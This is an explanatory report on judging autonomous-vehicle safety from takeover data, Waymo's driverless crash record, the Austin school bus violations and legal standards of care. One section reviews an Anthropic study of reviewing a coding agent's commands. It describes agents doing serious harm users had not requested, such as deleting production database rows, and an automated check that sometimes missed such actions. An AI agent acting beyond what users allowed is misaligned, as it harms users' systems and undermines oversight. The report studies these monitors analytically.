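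The department dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state approved new rules in April 2026 that instead require companies to report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, among other things. Hard braking is a promising measure because it depends less on judgement. The department's February proposal counts any braking on faster roads that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. It applies with and without a safety driver, so the two records should be easier to compare. Reports of system failures still leave room for judgement, since a car that works as designed but misreads a scene may not count as having failed.

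### Replaying the takeover

Working out what would have happened without each takeover is more informative. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019.

Waymo simulated what the car would have done without the takeover. The simulation started from the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment and ran the software version then in the car on the recorded sensor data. A newer version would have been misleading, because Waymo had already used those takeovers to improve it. Waymo then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.

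An overlap does not always mean there would have been a collision. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind drives into it. In reality, the driver behind would probably have slowed too. So when Schwall and colleagues found an overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

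The replay showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers, but it did show contact in 27. The cars also had 19 real contacts with an operator on board, so without operators there would have been about 46. For contacts of all kinds, m was therefore about 41%, and the supervised record understated the number by a factor of 2.4. Two real crashes with an operator on board and five more in the replays were severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, which gives a factor of 3.5 for crashes of that severity.

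These factors are far below a hundred, but they do not show that the operators were inattentive. In at least 13 of the 19 real contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, which an operator can rarely prevent. The factor for collisions that an operator could have prevented must be larger.

The estimates also depend on Waymo's own model of how other people react, which always predicts the same response to a given situation, although real drivers vary. In one replay, a car coming the wrong way hit the stopped Waymo car at 29 miles an hour because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. Under a different assumption, the replay might not have produced a crash. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Comparing the estimates with driverless operation would help, but Waymo had only 65,000 driverless miles at the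 time. The replays imply an average of about half a contact over that distance, and one occurred, but a single contact is too little evidence to confirm or reject the estimates.

### Why a falling takeover rate proves little

Disengagements usually become rarer as a company gains experience, but extending that trend doesn't show that the car will soon be safe enough alone. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted standard models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found that the models' forecasts could help a company plan its testing. In their longer 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues reject the same forecasts as an argument for safety.

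The number of takeovers depends on the supervisor as well as the car. In the example of the car that improved tenfold, takeovers fall from 990 to 80 per million miles while accidents double. An analyst who saw only the takeovers would report a 92% improvement. Drivers who come to trust the car may step in less often even when its software has not improved. Takeover counts also leave out dangerous moments that neither the software nor the driver notices and that end well by luck. A company judged by its disengagements has reason to reduce them, which is easier than making the car safer.

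Their other objection would apply even if every takeover were necessary and the driver never missed one. A falling trend over many updates does not mean that each update was an improvement. Safety depends on the latest update, which could have made the car much worse. A forecast based on the earlier trend cannot reflect this until failures start to occur sooner than it predicted.

Zhao and colleagues think these trends could be used to set the prior for conservative Bayesian inference. Someone would first have to remove the unnecessary takeovers from the data and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. The forecasting model would also need to have been right about 99% of the time when it claimed 99% confidence, and researchers have rarely tested such models at that level.

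### Testing the reviewer

With a software agent, researchers can measure m directly by showing the reviewer a dangerous command and seeing whether they stop it. Anthropic published such a study in August 2026, when it replaced human approval with an automated check as the default in its coding agent. The check is a model that examines the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own environment.

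A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. About 17% of testers stopped the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The check's performance stayed the same throughout.

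Having a person as well as the check would have added very little. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. So the commands the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise.

The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no code or customers of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 97% approval rate in real use doesn't show which group is more careful, because most of those requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem more willing to object to a whole plan than to a single command. Anthropic's commercial interest in more automatic operation is a reason for caution about these results too.

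The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Both figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so they do not show how often such harm happens in general. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose the automated check may have given the agent different work.

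Serious harm was 2.6 times as common under manual approval, but it should have been about eight times as common if the experiment's miss rates applied to these sessions and the agents were equally dangerous in both groups. The selection of sessions may explain some of the difference, but the check may also do worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

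If a company's agent has worked under reviewers like these testers, its record is already close to what it would have been had the agent worked alone. A record built up under the automated check understates the harm the agent would do alone. If the check misses 11% of dangerous commands, the agent would do about nine times as much harm without it. The company can use that record to decide whether to stop asking people for approval, but only if it keeps the check running.

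## What the driverless car record shows against human drivers

If cars have driven many miles with nobody at the wheel, outsiders don't have to estimate how many failures a safety driver prevented. Waymo has the longest driverless record that outsiders can inspect. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Remote helpers were on call, so the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and the helpers.

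Waymo compares how often its cars crashed over these miles with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
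| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The figures imply that driverless cars had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes are too few to estimate the reduction in serious crashes precisely. Allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

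### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven and how many crashes they have had. The same figures for human drivers are much harder to estimate, and each step involves a choice that could favour either the cars or the humans.

Crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers do not cover the same events. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 any physical contact counted. Human crash figures come from police reports, which omit most scrapes. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

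It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because counting crashes would make a robotaxi look worse than it is. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, they have one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that collides with a human driver after 100 miles has one crash in 100 miles, so it seems twice as dangerous, although both cases have one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

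Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the human injury rate by 1/(1 - 0.32), or about 1.47. Without this correction, Waymo's reported injury reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit these five cities. It makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers, since some of their airbag crashes must go unreported too.

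Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where robotaxis get much of their business. To adjust for this, Waymo weights the human crash rate for each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages. Late-night driving is more dangerous, so the comparison is biased against whichever side does more of it, which may well be Waymo.

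The benchmark leaves out freeways, which the driverless service did not use for most of the period covered. Including them would lower the human crash rate, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The exclusion is fair, but the results provide little evidence about the freeway driving that Waymo has since begun.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police data, which do not list untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Because nothing hit the Waymo, the crash would not have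 counted even on a city street. Human drivers also cause crashes like this, and the human benchmark omits them too, but the exclusion favors a car whose typical mistake is stopping in the wrong place.

### The insurance institute's check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, took a simpler approach. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the incident was not what most people would call a crash, such as a parking gate coming down on the car.

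For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes and counted all of them. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The city results below come from Teoh and colleagues, except for the intervals, which follow from the crash counts by a standard formula.

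| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

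Waymo had too few crashes in Austin to show whether it was safer than human drivers there. It had two, and human drivers would have had 1.93 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human one, and with one more it would have been 55% above. The data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own comparison its rate of injury crashes there is 84% lower than that of human drivers. The data on cyclists are similar. Waymo's rate of crashes with them was 19% above the human one in the IIHS data, but that was based on only three crashes. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

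The overall result depends on Teoh and colleagues' judgement of which crashes people report. Their sample included 372 driverless Waymo crashes of all kinds, of which they rated 25 as clearly reportable and 39 as "maybe". Counting only the clear cases would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers. They would have had to accept about 203 of the 372 as reportable, more than three times as many as they did, for Waymo's rate to match the human one.

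Teoh and colleagues also found that the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had rated as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones. They take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. But the percentages suggest it is slightly too low, since they imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, compared with the 159 counted. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymos, about 83 of their crashes involved the police. That would still be 59% below the human rate, so the way crashes were rated affects the size of the gap but probably not whether there is one.

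### Why San Francisco is hard to judge

In the IIHS study, Waymo's smallest clear advantage over human drivers was in San Francisco, at 35%, but Waymo's own figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. This is partly because California police records miss many crashes that only damaged property, which Waymo (2025) gave as a reason for no longer displaying comparisons of all police-reported crashes. The IIHS data are consistent with this explanation. More than half of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where drivers must report damage above $300, rather than California's $1,000. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers.

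The choice of area accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27, or about 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. The same correction makes the two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is still more than three and a half times as high. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where it drives most.

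Waymo's method is closer to the right comparison, since its cars do drive in those streets. But if 1.87 were the correct human rate in San Francisco, Waymo's reduction there would be 64%, and its reduction across all five cities would fall from 82% to about 71%. Waymo's cars have had somewhere between two thirds and four fifths fewer injury crashes than human drivers, depending on which streets are used to calculate the human rate.

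### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would result in about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would have been just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate.

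At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by the end of June 2026. On January 19, 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) covered a crash that September in which a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. In August 2026, after the period the data cover, a man died in Dallas when a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him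 to hit Waymo* (2026).

Two deaths where three would be expected from human drivers don't show whether a driverless fleet is safer, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time.

The national death rate is also a poor match for this record. It counts people killed on all roads, freeways included, while Waymo's benchmarks count vehicles involved in crashes on city streets. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in their four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. That rate would produce about six involvements in 271.3 million miles, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence on this measure therefore leans towards Waymo but just misses the usual 95% standard. If a third fatal crash occurred before July 2026, that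 chance rises to 15%.

Human driving has become safer again. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 for all of 2025. At the 2026 rate, a driverless car would need about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With three deaths, it would need about 760 million miles, which Waymo would take more than two years to reach at four million miles a week.

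At least one crash must be missing from the count of three serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless crashes before 2025 that Waymo had reported to NHTSA as serious. With the two deaths in 2025, that makes four. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a serious injury or a death, and it marks the severity as unknown if it cannot obtain the report. Perhaps the police graded the injury in the missing crash as less severe. Counting four crashes instead of three would lower the reduction only from 95% to 93%.

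Waymo also has some indirect evidence from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that driverless cars will cause fewer deaths because they do not speed or drive drunk. The simulations cannot show what new kinds of fatal mistake the software might make, because the original crashes all resulted from human driving.

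### Other operators

A crash count means little without mileage, as Waymo's record in Los Angeles shows. KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026) reports 219 Waymo crashes there in 2025 and 186 more by early October 2026, over 80% of them without injuries. The number of crashes had tripled, but the fleet had grown even faster and the crash rate per mile had fallen, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

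Outsiders can't calculate crash rates per mile for other robotaxi companies, because the law requires the companies to report crashes but not miles. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage.

Understanding AI reviewed the injury crash reports that companies filed between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Zoox, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, had five injury crashes, some with a safety driver on board. May Mobility, which operates in several small cities, had two. In one, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the wheel and the car hit a fire hydrant. Tesla had none in that period, after two in July 2025, but it redacts nearly all the important details from its reports, including the account of what happened, and its Austin service is far smaller than Waymo's.

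Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The IIHS sample includes 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported. Teoh and colleagues thought that the car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. For a short period, California's reports also made it possible to estimate crash rates for both companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared those rates with the rate for Uber drivers in San Francisco in 2020 and found a lower rate for driverless Waymos and a higher one for driverless Cruises. The samples were too small for a firm conclusion, but the difference between the companies is a reason not to treat driverless cars as one group with one safety record.

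China has a fleet of comparable size. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from those miles. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about such crashes.

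Trucks need a separate comparison. Waymo's record comes from passenger cars on city streets, while long-haul trucks are much heavier and spend most of their time on freeways. The comparison would require a trucking company to publish its own driverless miles and crashes, and someone to build a benchmark from human truck drivers on the same roads.

A small operator could soon show that its cars crash less often than people do if it released its mileage. At the human rate in the IIHS study, it would need only about 740,000 driverless miles without a police-reportable crash to show this with 95% confidence. If a company has driven that far and keeps its mileage secret, outsiders have no reason to assume that the result is good.

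### What critics say

Much of this evidence comes from Waymo, which counts its own miles, writes the crash reports and designed the main benchmark. Waymo responds that the law requires it to report crashes, that it publishes the data behind its figures, and that journals have reviewed its methods. The IIHS study does not rely on Waymo's benchmark, but it still uses the company's mileage and crash descriptions. An error in the mileage would therefore affect both studies, and only a rule requiring companies to report their miles, which Teoh and colleagues recommend, would fix that.

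Critics also point out, correctly, that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury figures because there are fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. But empty cars cannot explain most of the gap with human drivers, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Driving empty also adds traffic, which could offset some of the benefit, but at the injury rates in Waymo's comparison, each human-driven mile would have to be replaced by more than five robotaxi miles before injury crashes increased.

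Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, with better brakes and more safety equipment. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from about 25 million driverless miles with claims for human-driven cars. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than for those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

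Pooling software versions is a more serious problem, because a good record for old versions could hide a bad new one. Waymo answers that most of the miles are recent. Its cars had driven about 170 million miles by December 2025, so more than a third of the record comes from the first half of 2026. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of 2025, and it was still 82% in March (Waymo, 2026) and June. If the injury rate had doubled in the first half of 2026, the June figure would have fallen to about 75%. The steady figure rules out a large decline in safety, but not a bad update in the last few weeks, or one that affects only rare, severe crashes.

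Waymo's cars do not seem to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, although some people suspect that cautious robotaxis cause such crashes by stopping unexpectedly. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Front-to-rear collisions made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026 because other kinds had fallen more. Front-to-rear collisions were 48% below the human benchmark, while crashes at intersections were 96% below it. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48. In 24 of those, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have stopped.

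However, some of Waymo's stops were clearly wrong. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the car. The crash statistics record one injury but not how long the car stayed on his foot. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. According to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver*, 13 Waymos reportedly drove into closed or active freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, some of them at freeway speeds, putting road crews at risk.

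The broadest objection is that human drivers set too low a standard. A July 2026 headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* calls the bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than people have does not make a car safe. Their human figures include drivers who were drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo responds that it is asking a different question, which is how crashes change when its cars replace the driving that people actually do. Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers by the same method would also be hard. Police reports give some idea of how many crashes involve alcohol, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and paying attention, which is needed to calculate a crash rate for those drivers.

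## Which human standard a machine should meet

A driver with a clean record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, although they injured far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers did. When an Austin television station asked about the latest case, Waymo began its reply by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman reads this as a request to overlook the violations because the cars are safe on the whole. The school district was complaining about particular acts, and a low injury rate does not show that those acts were acceptable.

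### The school bus case

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed the bus. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between November 5 and 17. By then it had received 12 citations, but none of the cars had hit anyone.

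Koopman doubts this explanation, because in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a Waymo in Atlanta passed a school bus with its stop arm out. Violations were easier to count in Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district found five violations in the two weeks after Waymo told it that the software updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received them. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.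 In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but more violations followed. On December 19, a Waymo drove past a bus as a child was preparing to cross the street to it, according to Education Week (2026). By mid-January, the Austin count had reached 24 violations.

The case is still open. In November 2026 NHTSA began a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The query could lead to another recall, but NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has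 had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If that means its cars now stop, the improvement is large, because at the previous autumn's pace Austin alone would have recorded more than 20 further violations in the school weeks since March.

### Whether people do any better

Human drivers illegally pass school buses too. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease Still Too Many* reports that 101,334 bus drivers saw 56,024 illegal passes on one day of the 2025–26 school year, or about one pass per bus every two days.

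Koopman argues that Waymo did worse than this. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, while the district had roughly 7,000 in an area with about 700,000 residents, or one per 100 people. The comparison overstates the gap, because a Waymo car drives about six times as far in a week as an ordinary American car. Adjusting for distance reduces the difference from twelvefold to about twofold, or to about sixfold if the district's violations cover a whole year, since Waymo's occurred in only about four months. These figures are rough, and a proper comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

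Koopman also points out, more tellingly, that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in Austin that semester did not get a second ticket. A ticketed driver usually learns from the mistake, but every car in a fleet runs the same software and will keep making the same mistake until engineers find a fix that works.

### Would a pause have prevented injuries?

Waymo's refusal to pause is easier to defend than it looks. Its 200 Austin cars probably drove about 65,000 miles a week during the hours in question. If people had driven those miles instead, at the injury rates in Waymo's own comparison, there would have been one more injury crash about every five weeks. Waymo's cars passed seven or eight buses in five weeks, so a pause would have reduced injuries only if more than about 13% of those passes injured somebody. By the formula for clean records, 24 passes without an injury are just enough to rule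 out a rate above 12%.

This calculation counts every injury equally, although a child hit by a car is likely to be hurt worse than most people in an injury crash. It also assumes that Waymo could only keep driving as before or stop altogether. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have kept its cars off bus routes at pick-up times, had them treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or put safety drivers back in the cars for those hours. Any of these would have kept most of the benefit and removed most of the danger, so the good average was a weak reason to change nothing.

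To pass Koopman's test, a robotaxi must be no more dangerous than a careful and competent human driver in each kind of situation, considered separately. This is one of several standards a regulator could choose.

### Five possible standards

Suppose a car is passing parked cars near a school, where the speed limit is 25 miles an hour, and a child steps out 40 feet ahead. The table gives invented but plausible speeds and reaction times for five kinds of driver. The last column gives the distance each needs to stop on a dry road, calculated as vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate, here 23 feet per second squared.

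| Standard | Speed | Reaction time | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 30 mph | 1.5 seconds | 108 feet |
| Sober, attentive driver | 25 mph | 1.0 second | 66 feet |
| Careful and competent driver | 15 mph | 1.0 second | 33 feet |
| Expert driver | 15 mph | 0.7 seconds | 26 feet |
| Best available machine | 15 mph | 0.2 seconds | 15 feet |

A machine held to the standard of the average driver may break the speed limit and hit the child at 30 miles an hour, because that standard forbids only driving worse than people usually do. It would also excuse much of what happened in Austin. According to the NTSB, in the January incident in which a remote helper gave the wrong answer, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and four human drivers passed the bus before the Waymo moved again.

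A machine that matched a sober, attentive driver would not speed or react slowly, but it would still hit this child at about 24 miles an hour. A careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child appeared, because parked cars near a school are warning enough. The careful and competent standard therefore forbids passing the parked cars at 25 miles an hour, and it excuses a collision only if the child steps out less than 33 feet ahead. The expert standard reduces that distance to 26 feet, at which many careful drivers could not avoid a collision.

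If the standard is the best available machine, the car must avoid some collisions that no human could. A system that met this standard when it went on sale could fail it a year later because a competitor's system had improved.

The choice also depends on whether the standard applies to the car's behavior or to the outcome. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds could pass the parked cars at 25 miles an hour and still stop in 37 feet, so this child would be safe even though the car had not slowed down. But if the child stepped out 20 feet ahead, the machine would hit them at about 19 miles an hour, while the careful human would hit them at 15. Quick reactions can replace some caution, but an examiner has to check the outcome at many distances before accepting them as a substitute.

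### The reasonable person

Courts have long judged conduct against that of an imagined human. In American and English law, a person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. Someone who sues must also show that the lack of care harmed them.

CALI's *Negligence*, an American textbook chapter, explains that the negligence standard is objective, so what the defendant thought or intended makes no difference. Inexperience does not lower the standard either. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company could not excuse a crash by saying that its software was still learning.

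The reasonable person is not the average person, who sometimes speeds or looks at a phone. But the reasonable person does not take every possible precaution either, since some cost too much for the little risk they remove. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that passing a stopped school bus kills a child once in a million passes, and that a court values the loss at $10 million. P × L is then $10. Keeping an empty car waiting for another minute costs far less than that, so driving on is negligent even if the chance of harm is tiny.

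The reasonable-person standard does not fit a machine well. A human driver in an emergency has only a moment to decide, and a court takes that into account. Emmons (2020) points out in *Reasonable Robot Standard* that an automated car's response is programmed beforehand, which raises the question of whether a harmful choice was premeditated. This is only partly true of learned software, because its engineers do not choose each response, though they do have months to test them. In *Evolution of the Reasonable Automated Vehicle*, Smith asks separately what makes a driver, a vehicle and a design reasonable. The answers can differ, since a company may follow a sensible design process and still produce a car that drives carelessly on a particular street.

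### What British, UN and European rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

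The second aim is about overall risk, but the first is ambiguous. A "level of safety" could mean an average over all driving or the car's behaviour in each situation. If it means an average, a car could offset a few absurd mistakes with excellent driving elsewhere. The Act also requires a vehicle to be capable of travelling legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. One violation would therefore not disqualify a car, but repeating it many times might.

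The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government called for evidence on what the safety principles should contain. It planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and in situations it does not specify, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a test of conduct, so a car that could have prevented a foreseeable collision fails it however few collisions it has overall. UN negotiators have since drafted a regulation for automated driving in general, and a vote is planned for June 2026.

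The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, relies more on rates. It compares the overall risk with that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations, and suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible limit. This is much stricter than the human rate in the United States, where drivers cause about 2.7 deaths in that time if they average 25 miles an hour.

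Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, use the EU regulation and Britain's Highway Code to work out what careful and competent driving involves. They describe a careful driver as one who obeys traffic law and anticipates hazards, and a competent driver as one who has the skill and judgement to control the vehicle. A car that parks across two spaces without hitting anything has still not parked competently. They also think national collision statistics alone cannot show, before a car goes into service, that it will reduce risk.

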